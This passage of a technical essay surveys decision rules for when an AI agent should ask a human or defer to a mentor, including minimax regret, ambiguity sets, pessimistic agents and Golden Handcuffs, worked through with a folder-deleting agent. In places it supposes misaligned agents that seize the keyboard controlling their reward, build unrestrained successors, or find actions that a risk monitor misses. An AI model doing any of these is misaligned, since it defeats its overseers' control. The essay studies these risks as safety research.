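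The robot first drops any feature that it would leave alone under every possible set of permissions. For each group of k remaining features, it calculates how much worse its plan could turn out than if it had asked about the best group, and it chooses the group with the smallest shortfall. In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with random questions and with a faster greedy method. The greedy method often did as well when k was small. The difference was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. Their 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that knows of no safe plan and has to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

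Minimax regret makes Zhang and colleagues' robot more efficient, but the robot is safe because it treats unknown features as locked. A disk-cleaning agent with the same default would leave every folder it had no permission to delete. With that default, a badly chosen question could make the agent miss a gain of 10 but could never cause a loss of 1000.

### Likelihood, extra options and missing models

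Minimax regret ignores how likely each state is, so evidence affects the decision only if it rules out a state entirely. Suppose the agent has asked about a million folders and no owner needed any of them. As long as the next owner might need theirs, the largest regret from deleting is still 1000, so the agent asks again. If owners need one folder in 10,000, the agent loses an average of 0.9 each time it asks instead of deleting. The agent can take likelihood into account by considering only probabilities close to its own estimate, but its decision then depends on that estimate again.

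The rule can also lead an agent to ignore useful information, which was Savage's complaint about Wald's version. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, proves that in any problem with two final actions and at least three states, there is some useful experiment that a minimax agent will ignore, whether it uses payoffs or regrets. Suppose the agent can't reach the owner but can pay for a scan that reveals whether the folder is a redundant backup. If it is, the agent can safely delete it. If it isn't, the owner may or may not need it, and the minimax regret is 9.9, the same as before the scan. The agent therefore won't pay anything for the scan, even if nine folders in ten are redundant backups.

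Sadler defends minimax regret against this criticism on two grounds. First, a Bayesian agent also refuses to pay for some relevant experiments, as the agent with p at 0.2 does with the colleague's answer. Second, there is always some experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for, whereas an agent using Wald's rule sometimes sees no value in any. In the folder example, an agent using Wald's rule would never pay for the owner's answer, while a minimax-regret agent would pay up to 9.9. This is a fair reason to prefer minimax regret to Wald's rule, but it gives little help to an agent that can only ask for the scan.

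Another problem is that adding an option the agent would never choose can change its choice between two others. Suppose the agent can't ask or randomise, and can either leave the folder or compress it. Compressing has a payoff of 6 if the folder is disposable and −8 if the owner needs it. The largest regret is 6 from leaving and 8 from compressing, so the agent leaves the folder. Now add the option of deleting it, with the usual payoffs. The best payoff for a disposable folder rises from 6 to 10, so the largest regret from leaving rises to 10. The largest regret from compressing stays at 8, and the largest regret from deleting is 1000, so the agent now compresses the folder.

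Many decision theorists regard such reversals as irrational. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead uses them to identify where a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. The practical difficulty for a designer is that the agent's behavior depends on which options she lists, so adding an action that nobody would take can change what happens to the folder.

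She also has to list the states. An agent that gives "needed" a probability of 0 will still ask under minimax regret if that state is on its list, which is an improvement over VOI. But if the agent recognises only caches, build leftovers and duplicates, deleting has a regret of 0 in every state it considers, so it deletes the folder without asking. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a similar gap, in which an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it because its model doesn't include that effect. Zhang and colleagues' robot would ask about the rug only if someone had listed it as a feature.

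If the designer listed every conceivable state, a single far-fetched one could stop the agent from asking. Suppose the list includes a state in which asking a question gets the agent permanently switched off, at a loss of 1000. The largest regret of asking is then about 1000, so the agent goes back to leaving almost every folder and deleting about one in a hundred at random. VOI would weight this state by its probability, but minimax regret does not, so the designer has to judge which states are too unlikely to include, even though the rule was supposed to make judgments of likelihood unnecessary.

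*Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that an agent use incomplete models instead of a list of complete ones. Each model would place some constraints on the environment and leave the rest open, and the agent would apply minimax regret to the rest. This would let a designer state only what she was sure of. But "every folder is a cache, a build leftover or a duplicate" is also a constraint, and an agent that accepted it would still delete the owner's folder without asking.

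## Allowing for a bounded error in the model

Minimax regret counts every state on the list equally, so one far-fetched state can change what the agent does. VOI weights the states by a single prior, so one badly wrong probability can also change the agent's choice. As a middle approach, the agent can keep the prior, assume that it is wrong by at most a stated amount, and look for the worst case among the distributions within that distance of the prior. Decision theorists call this set of distributions the ambiguity set.

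Let A be the ambiguity set, and let r(s) be the regret, in state s, of the action the agent would take without asking. The agent asks if

max over P′ in A of Σₛ P′(s) · r(s) > c

For a single prior, the sum is the upper limit on VOI, and a truthful answer from the owner reaches it. So if A contains only the agent's prior, this is the ordinary rule. If A contains every distribution, the left side is the largest regret of the planned action, which is Eilat and Eliaz's bound of 1000. The disk-cleaning agent with p = 0.0001 plans to delete the folder, so its sum is 1000p′, and it asks the owner when A contains any p′ above 0.001. Its designer no longer has to get p right, but she does have to decide how large its error might be.

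### The Kullback-Leibler ball

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P′ from P is Σₛ P′(s) · ln(P′(s)/P(s)). It is the average evidence against P that each observation would provide if P′ were true, in units called nats. A ball of radius ρ contains every P′ whose divergence from P is at most ρ. For the folder, the divergence is

D = p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The KL divergence of p′ = 0.001 from p = 0.0001 is 0.0023 − 0.0009, or about 0.0014 nats. With any larger radius, the agent asks. Reaching the true rate of 0.2 would take a radius of about 1.34 nats, but the agent doesn't need a ball that large to decide to ask.

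| Agent's p | Radius needed to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0059 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0128 |
| 1 in 10^100 | 0.22 |
| 0 | no finite radius |

The required radius grows slowly as p shrinks, so the ball works well when p is far too low but not zero. But at p = 0 the ratio p′/p is infinite for every positive p′, and no finite ball contains a distribution in which the owner might need the folder. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) therefore considers only distributions that give zero probability to everything the original prior rules out.

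Swapping P and P′ in the formula removes this limit. An agent with p = 0 could then reach p′ = 0.001 with a radius of about 0.001 nats. But "needed" would still have to be on the agent's list of states.

### Contamination

Epsilon-contamination, which comes from robust statistics, allows for a small chance ε that the model is completely wrong. The ambiguity set contains every mixture

P′ = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

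where Q can be any distribution over the listed states. The worst Q puts all its weight on the state with the largest regret, L, so the worst expected regret is (1 − ε) times the agent's own expected regret, plus εL. For the folder with ε = 0.002, this is about 0.1 + 2 = 2.1. With p = 0 it is still 2, so the agent asks in both cases.

This protection makes the agent ask more questions. It asks whenever εL exceeds c, the cost of a question, so an agent with ε = 0.002 asks before every action whose worst loss L is more than 500c. Learning doesn't change this, because evidence can reduce the agent's own expected regret but not εL.

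Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent's model holds p fixed at 0.0001 and the first 10,000 folders all turn out to be disposable. One possible Q predicts 10,000 disposable folders followed by one that the owner needs. This Q gave the observed run a probability of 100 percent, while the agent's model gave it 37 percent, so the evidence favours Q. The worst-case probability that the owner needs the next folder rises from 0.21 percent to 0.55 percent.

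Contamination therefore works like the catch-all hypothesis with its loss set as high as possible and its probability never allowed to fall. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the agent's current belief, by contrast, lets the agent stop asking. If evidence brings p down to one in a million, a ball with a radius of 0.0014 nats includes probabilities only up to about 0.0003, and the worst expected regret is 0.3. A designer would want this if the evidence justified the agent's confidence. But the probabilities in the ball fall towards zero in the same way if the agent became confident by mistake, because the ball's position depends only on p and not on how the agent arrived at it.

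### Doubt as a penalty

In economics, the best-known theory of this kind is the robust control approach that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001. As Lanzani sets it out, the decision maker imagines an opponent who can replace the model P with a worse one but pays a penalty for moving away from it. The value of an action a is

min over P′ of ( E_P′[u(a)] + D(P′ ‖ P)/λ )

where λ measures the decision maker's concern that the model is wrong. At λ close to 0, any change to the model is too expensive for the opponent, and the rule reduces to expected payoff. A larger λ gives the opponent more freedom. With p = 0.0001, the disk-cleaning agent deletes the folder if λ is below about 0.0036 and asks if it is higher. With p = 0 it deletes at every λ, because the penalty for making "needed" possible is infinite.

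This rule uses payoffs instead of regrets. An agent that follows Wald's rule over all states never asks about the folder. If it instead compares worst expected payoffs within a Kullback-Leibler ball around p = 0.0001, it asks when the ball's radius is between 0.0014 and about 8 nats. At larger radii, the worst p′ in the ball exceeds 0.9 and the agent leaves the folder alone.

Hansen and Sargent's λ is a constant. Lanzani makes it depend on how well the agent's models have explained its experience:

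λ = LLR / (κt)

Here t is the number of periods so far and κ is a positive constant. LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the agent's history under the best model in a broader set with its probability under the best of the agent's own models. If the agent's own models fit as well as any model in the broader set, LLR is zero and the concern disappears.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable κ, this rule has two properties. First, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least about what it could have guaranteed whatever happened. In the folder example, always leaving guarantees 0, whereas an ordinary agent with p stuck at 0.0001 averages −192. Second, if one of the agent's models is nearly right, its concern causes almost no loss beyond what a correctly specified agent might suffer by settling into a poor habit. In some problems, rules whose concern grows much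 faster or much more slowly with misfit lack at least one of these properties.

The agent may never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's main application, a central bank's model leaves out the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While the bank is cautious, its model fits well and its concern about the model fades, so it becomes aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to caution. Concern can also make an error worse. A buyer who doesn't realise that sellers of better goods ask for more will bid too low, and will bid even lower when they doubt their model.

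The theory has two gaps when an agent is confidently wrong. Its guarantees assume that the agent observes the outcomes that determine its payoffs. If complaints never reach the disk-cleaning agent, λ stays at zero, for the same reason that the idle artist's concern would fade. Lanzani also assumes that every model the agent considers gives positive probability to everything that can happen. Even the theory's most suspicious agents consider only worst cases that are possible under at least one of their models.

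### What a wrong prior costs a forecaster

If data do arrive, a prior can be wrong by a large amount without doing lasting harm to predictions. Hong Jun Jeon and Benjamin Van Roy prove a bound on this harm in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*. Let P be the correct prior over the unknown parameters and Q the learner's prior. If P and Q rule out exactly the same possibilities, then over T predictions

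average error ≤ D(P ‖ Q)/T + S(T)

The error of a prediction is the divergence between the learner's forecast and that of someone who knows the parameters. S(T) bounds the error that even a learner with the correct prior would make, and it goes to zero as T grows. If the correct prior lies within a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius ρ around the learner's, having the wrong prior adds at most ρ nats to the bound in total, however many predictions the learner makes. By similar reasoning, an agent that assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the true rate of needed folders has a total error of at most ln(10^9), or about 20.7 nats, which over a thousand folders averages at most about 0.02 nats per folder.

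If Q rules out the truth, the bound includes another term, which does not shrink as the learner gets more data. In one of Jeon and Van Roy's examples, a learner predicts a quantity from d features but ignores one of them. The term is then 1/(2dσ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten features and a variance of 0.1, it is 0.5 nats per prediction.

The bound covers errors in the prior but assumes that the learner knows how the data depend on the parameters, so it doesn't cover an agent that misjudges the colleague's reliability. The bound also measures error in nats, without regard to payoffs. Predicting a rate of 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.001 adds 0.0014 nats per folder whether a wrongful deletion loses 10 or a million. Finally, the bound takes the stream of data as given, so it doesn't help an agent that gets no data because it never asks.

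### Robust experimental design

Like the agent, statisticians who plan experiments use a model to decide what to observe before they have any data. In Bayesian experimental design, they choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average divergence between their beliefs after the result and before it. Unlike VOI, that measure doesn't depend on whether the result would change a decision.

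Go and Isaac make this choice robust by judging each experiment at the worst prior in a Kullback-Leibler ball. In their example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of a condition and can use one of two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18.4 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. At 50 percent, both tests have an expected gain of about 0.22 nats. With a radius of 0.02 nats, the chance can range from about 40 to 60 percent. Within that range, the gain can fall to 0.195 for test A but only to 0.208 for test B, so a cautious doctor chooses test B.

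This kind of caution helps an agent choose between questions, but it also gives the agent less reason to ask any. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has p = 0.003, so the owner's answer is worth 3. Within 0.0014 nats, the lowest value of the answer is about 0.6, and an agent using this worst case would stop asking. Go and Isaac also describe a "risk-loving" version that looks for the highest gain in the ball. That version is safer for deciding whether to ask before deleting a folder.

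Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, let the opponent change both the prior and the way results depend on the unknown quantities. They show that the experimenter's best response is to raise the likelihood of each result to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. A larger ambiguity set means a smaller α, so the experimenter learns less from each result.

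In one of their experiments, a planner divides 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate the response rate for each. In the planner's model, the number of responses varies only as coin tosses would, but in truth the rates also fluctuate. The table gives the typical error of the estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

| α | Random division | Division chosen by the planner |
|---|---|---|
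| 1 (standard method) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Under the standard method, planning reduced the error by only about 3 percent compared with a random division. At α = 0.115, planning reduced the error by 21 percent, and the result was a third better than the standard method's. The standard method's expected information gains are still larger, but Abdulsamad and colleagues call that comparison "inherently self-referential" because those gains are calculated as if the method's own model were true. An agent's VOI is unreliable for the same reason when the agent is confidently wrong.

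Too much caution was worse than none. In a related comparison, the error at α = 0.011 was 0.120. As α approaches 0, the opponent can make every experiment uninformative, so the planner assigns no value to any of them.

Learning less from each result can also make an agent harder to correct. If the colleague, who is right nine times in ten, says a folder is needed, the odds that the owner needs it should rise ninefold. At α = 0.115, they rise by a factor of only about 1.3. The method protects against misleading data, but the disk-cleaning agent already gives a good warning too little weight.

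*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that can give suspicious results less weight. In a test of choosing when to measure a drug's concentration, this method often did best when half the data were likely to be outliers or the noise was not of the expected kind. When the model was correct, it learned more slowly than the standard method.

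### Setting the radius

With only two states, a Kullback-Leibler ball is a range of probabilities. A radius of 0.0014 nats around p = 0.0001 covers every probability from 0 to 0.001. A designer who can justify that radius can presumably also justify setting p to 0.001, as a defender of the standard theory would recommend. The ball is more useful when there are many states and she can't say which probability is wrong, but then it is harder for her to tell what a given radius means.

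Go and Isaac think it is unlikely in most cases that the radius can be estimated definitely in advance. Barlas and colleagues make a similar point about the setting that controls how fast their method learns, since most ways of choosing it require data an experimenter doesn't yet have. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat α as a subjective choice, much like the prior.

In one method, which Lanzani traces to work from 2003, the decision maker guards against any model that a statistical test on the available data could not reliably distinguish from the current one. Suppose the agent has data on 1,000 folders. A test that rejects a rate of 0.0001 if any owner needed a folder will be wrong 10 percent of the time if that rate is correct, and 37 percent of the time if the rate is really 0.001. The higher rate should therefore stay in the ball. With 10,000 folders, a test that rejects the lower rate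 if at least four folders were needed is wrong at most about 2 percent of the time, whichever rate is correct, so the ball can shrink.

If an agent deletes folders without asking and hears no complaints, it hasn't learned the outcome for any of them, so this method gives it no reason to shrink the ball. Folders whose outcome the agent never saw must not count as evidence, as with Schipper's rule for new kinds.

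The designer also has to choose which alternatives the test considers. Lanzani points out that when outcomes can take a continuous range of values, an unrestricted set of alternatives always fits infinitely better than the agent's models, because it includes a distribution that puts all its weight on exactly what happened. The test is informative only if the designer restricts the set, and the agent can't detect a departure that she left out.

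Even a large record of outcomes may mislead if the agent chose which ones to collect. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides a learner's prediction error into three parts. The first is the error of the best model available to the learner, which no amount of data can reduce. The second is the distance between the learner's current model and that best one. The third depends on whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other, which depends on where the learner collected its data. In a test on locating sources of sound with a wrong model, the standard method's error rose slightly as it gathered more data.

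The disk-cleaning agent chooses its data in a similar way. If it asks only about folders with unfamiliar names, it will learn how often it is wrong about those, but not how often it is wrong about the folders it assumes are old build files and deletes without asking. A radius large enough for the first group may be much too small for the second.

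## Planning for the worst plausible model and deferring to a mentor

An ambiguity set can also hold whole models of the world, each of which predicts what will follow from any sequence of actions. An agent can then plan for the worst model in the set. When a mentor (a human or trusted policy) might do much better, the agent can let the mentor choose the action. The mentor then deletes the folder or leaves it alone, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a reply, which it could misread the way it misread the colleague's warning.

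### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with beliefs about the world and about its mentor. Its world-models give the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions, and its mentor-models are guesses about how the mentor chooses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

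1. It ranks its world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected future reward in the worst of those models. Call that reward Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and works out the reward X that such a mentor would get in such a world.
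4. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y + Z, where Z is a fresh positive random number, for example one between 0 and 2. It also defers if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Deferring carries no penalty in this model, so the random margin Z replaces the question cost c from the ordinary rule.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent assigns probability 0.9999 to a world-model in which the folder is disposable and 0.0001 to one in which the folder's owner needs it.

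| β | Models that count | Worst payoff from deleting | Worst payoff from leaving | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | disposable | 10 | 0 | delete |
| 0.999 | disposable | 10 | 0 | delete |
| 0.9999 | both | −1000 | 0 | leave |

The harmful model has no effect until β reaches 0.9999. Below that, the agent plans to delete the folder and sees no way for a mentor to do better, so it never defers. At 0.9999, it plans to leave the folder. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving is worth about 0.99 and deleting a disposable folder is worth 1. If the agent expects the mentor to delete the folder and Z is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, it defers about one time in 200.

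β therefore has to match the agent's confidence in its own mistake. If the agent gave the harmful model one chance in a billion, β would have to be 0.999999999. The doubt also has to lie between models. An agent whose only world-model says that owners need one folder in 10,000, at random, expects 9.899 from deleting and does so at every β.

### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment and its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent's own plan is, in the limit, worth at least as much as the mentor's policy, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that, for any sufficiently simple event that has never happened, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it.

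The third result covers any event E that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within a set budget of time and memory. The proof pairs the true environment with a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the second environment's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true environment's. If β is high enough to include the second environment, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds a better plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, defers to the mentor.

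The remaining risk is that misleading evidence pushes the truth, and the twin with it, out of the set. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. This gives

P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the twin's prior probability. Suppose the true model starts at 0.01 and its twin at a thousandth of that. To keep the risk below 5 percent, β must be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model already has most of the probability when the agent takes over. This helps less than one might hope, because the twin is still a thousand times less likely than the truth, and β must still be at least 0.99995.

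The twin closely resembles Leike and Hutter's hell, but the pessimistic agent can rule out the twin if the mentor causes E and rewards continue. AIXI had no such way to rule out hell.

The result is relevant to unknown unknowns because designers don't have to describe the event they fear. They need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, as the paper's first author explains in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). His example is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead". An action that will lead to disaster only later also counts as an event, but recognising it may take far more computation than recognising the disaster itself.

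The agent can still outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. For harder problems, Cohen and Hutter argue informally, and with some hesitation, that people "very often" overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real. An agent with β at 0.99 could exploit many of those patterns.

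### Copying the mentor

An agent that aims only to imitate its mentor does not need a model of the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers several models of its mentor. It includes a model if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models that are at least as likely, including itself. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any included model gives that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks its mentor.

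For example, one model might predict that the owner always deletes folders like this one, and another that the owner never does. The lowest probability is then 0 for both deleting and not deleting, so the imitator always asks. But if the second model has a probability of 0.0001, the imitator considers it only when α is 0.0001 or less.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 models of the travel agent, one of them correct, and α was 10^−14. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client's request. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

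### Golden Handcuffs

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a design from April 2026, maximises ordinary expected reward but is cautious because of an imagined loss. Its prior is universal, meaning that it includes every computable world. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also gives some probability to worlds where the reward is −L, a large negative number that the designer chooses. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

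A mentor takes over in two situations. The first is a safety trigger, which applies whenever the agent's predicted value for its best option is −1 or lower. If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L from now on, and expects at most 1 otherwise, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1000, this bound reaches −1 when q is about 0.002. With q = 0.0001, L would have to be almost 20,000. If only deletion looks this dangerous, the trigger does not apply, because the agent can leave the folder alone.

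The second is a random episode, in which a mentor acts so that the agent can learn from the results. At step t, an episode begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. Episodes start regardless of what the agent believes, so even an agent certain that deletion is harmless can't avoid them. If each episode lasted for one folder, the owner would handle about 150 of the first thousand folders. If the owner actually needs one in five folders, about 30 of those 150 would be needed, and the agent could learn this if the owner said so.

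#### Why simple new events look dangerous

The safety proof uses stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads a given history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end. Most histories have no natural stopping point, but if a simple event E has just happened for the first time, a short program can read until E happens and then halt.

A universal prior also contains a program that runs an ordinary world alongside this one and switches to a reward of −L forever as soon as it halts. Until then it predicts as well as the ordinary world does, so experience does not count against it. When E first happens, the agent must therefore give the switch to −L a probability of at least roughly 2^−K(E), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is large enough, this small probability brings the predicted value down to −1. The precise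 condition is

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on E. When L meets this condition, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds with high probability, while this one has no exceptions.

#### How often the mentor has to act

A larger L covers more complicated events but also sets off the trigger more often. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

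L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number is finite because the agent gives a negative reward some appreciable probability each time the trigger applies. When the reward turns out not to be negative, the evidence favours the true environment over the agent's overall prediction, and the total evidence it can gain this way is limited to ln(1/w). The table takes γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−100.

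| L | Probability of −L that sets off the trigger | Largest whole number for K(E) + C | Bound on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.002 | 9 bits | 6.9 million steps |
| 1 million | 0.000002 | 19 bits | 6.9 billion steps |
| 1 billion | 0.000000002 | 29 bits | 6.9 trillion steps |

Each extra bit of complexity doubles the bound. Nine bits is a little more than one typed character, which is hardly enough to describe any event, and C uses up some of those bits. The value of w is also optimistic, since it implies that about a dozen characters could describe the true environment. If the description took a million bits, the bound for L = 1000 would rise to about 69 billion steps. These are upper limits, and the agent might defer much less often in practice.

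Random episodes take up at most T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1 − γ)) of the first T steps. As T grows, this share of all steps goes to zero, and so does the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor. But the decline is slow. With γ = 0.99, the bound is larger than T until T reaches about 100 million, and at a trillion steps it is still 7 percent of T. Around the millionth step, each episode lasts about 230 steps and starts about 100 steps after the previous one ends, so mentors are in charge roughly 70 percent of the time.

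### Traps and sane advisors

Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the limit. They point out that no agent can have a general bound on regret, because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example. One action earns a reward of 1 each time, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, any method it uses will do badly in one of the two possible worlds.

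Kosoy's solution lets the agent delegate an action to an advisor, who fills the mentor's role. The advisor must be "sane", meaning they never enter a trap and, in every state, have more than some minimum probability ε of taking the action that is best in the long run. In the example, the agent needs to delegate only once, because whichever action the advisor takes must be the safe one.

The agent samples a hypothesis at regular intervals and follows the policy that is best under it. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it still considers possible, and if the advisor would never take that action under any one of them, it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise even the remotest possibility of a trap would make it delegate. If the disk-cleaning agent assigns probability 0.0001 to a hypothesis under which the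 owner would never delete the folder, that hypothesis leads to delegation only if η is 0.0001 or lower.

With suitable settings, the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so extending it from 100 steps to a million multiplies the delegation bound by ten and divides the regret bound by ten. These rates are much better than the Golden Handcuffs agent's.

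In return, Kosoy makes stronger assumptions. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the agent starts with equal probability on each of its N hypotheses, so it never starts out confident in a wrong one. The regret bound also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). With 10,000 hypotheses, each starting at probability 0.0001, that factor is more than a million.

### When the truth is not in the class

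The results on matching the mentor and deferring less over time require one of the agent's models to be true. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as harmless in principle, because an agent could consider every computable world. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, find it implausible for any agent running on a real computer. The world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable set of models can include a complete description of the world.

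The safety proof for Golden Handcuffs depends less on this assumption. The prior must contain the programs that switch to −L, but the proof does not use w, the probability of the true environment, which appears only in the bounds on deferral and regret. If the prior left out the true environment, the agent might keep deferring forever or do worse than its mentors, but it would still not be the first to cause a simple event. Cohen and Hutter's safety bound, by contrast, gets worse as the true model's probability falls.

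A practical agent is unlikely to have such a rich prior. The agent in the earlier example recognises only caches, build leftovers and duplicates, so deletion is harmless in all its world-models. With these world-models, Cohen and Hutter's agent would delete the owner's folder at any β. Watching the owner leave similar folders alone would not help, because the agent updates its world-models only on observations and rewards. It would conclude only that the owner tends to pass up a gain of 10.

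Kosoy's agent treats the advisor's choices as evidence about the world, because each of its hypotheses pairs a world with an advisor who is sane in that world. But if the advisor does something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, the algorithm has to divide by zero, and Kosoy's analysis allows it to do anything at that point.

As with minimax regret, one response is to use incomplete models. In infra-Bayesianism, which Aryal and colleagues implement, a hypothesis can be a set of possible environments with no probabilities attached, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. In a small test with repeated choices and no changing states, their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar approach for a system that vetoes dangerous actions. They hope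 to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, but they list this as an open problem.

### Approximating the ideal agent

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly. A version of Cohen and Hutter's agent with a limited class of models is computable but far too slow to use. Cohen and Hutter say that any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning will also help their agent. The Golden Handcuffs paper cites recent work suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate universal prediction. If so, existing training methods might be adaptable.

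In the forum post, michaelcohen proposes training an adversary to replace the search for the worst model. The adversary would look for a simple world-model that fits past observations and under which the agent's plan would go badly. He concedes that approximations might invalidate the safety results. The proof requires the twin to be in the set, and an adversary that failed to find it would let the agent go ahead. Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry, that an agent might learn to find actions whose danger a trained risk estimator misses.

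### The price in useful novelty

The Golden Handcuffs agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If a result is simple to describe and no mentor has ever achieved it, the agent won't achieve it either. Its designers suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can formally verify that they are safe.

Similarly, michaelcohen doubts how useful his agent would be at a β high enough for people to be confident in its safety. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, concludes that such an agent might always defer. In the post, michaelcohen suggests that a much lower β may be enough for the most worrying cases. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard. To avoid this, a pessimistic agent need only take the first possibility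 seriously, because under that model seizing the keyboard would upset the operators and earn little reward.

Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions and "died" if a reward exceeded a certain level. There were 1024 theories of how rewards worked, all equally likely at first. A guardrail blocked any action that was too dangerous under at least one plausible theory, with α again setting how plausible a theory had to be. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

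α must be below about 0.00005 for the proof to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the guardrail does not underestimate the danger. At that end of the range, the guardrail blocked almost everything. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions could make the guardrail less restrictive.

### What the mentor does first

Neither precedent guarantee covers events that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter argue that mentoring still requires less of people than supervision does, because a supervisor has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when the agent begins it, while a mentor only has to avoid carrying one out. A complicated route to disaster may be hard to recognise, but a mentor is unlikely to follow it by accident.

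A mentor's mistake can still remove the protection. If the owner once deletes a folder that a colleague needs, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer covers that kind of deletion. The Golden Handcuffs guarantee weakens more gradually. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause any of its first 36 occurrences, so one mistake by a mentor would not let the agent cause the event.

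Golden Handcuffs acknowledges that a mentor who takes over inherits whatever the agent and other mentors have already done, which may make a disaster harder to avoid. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

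## Asking wherever past help does not reach

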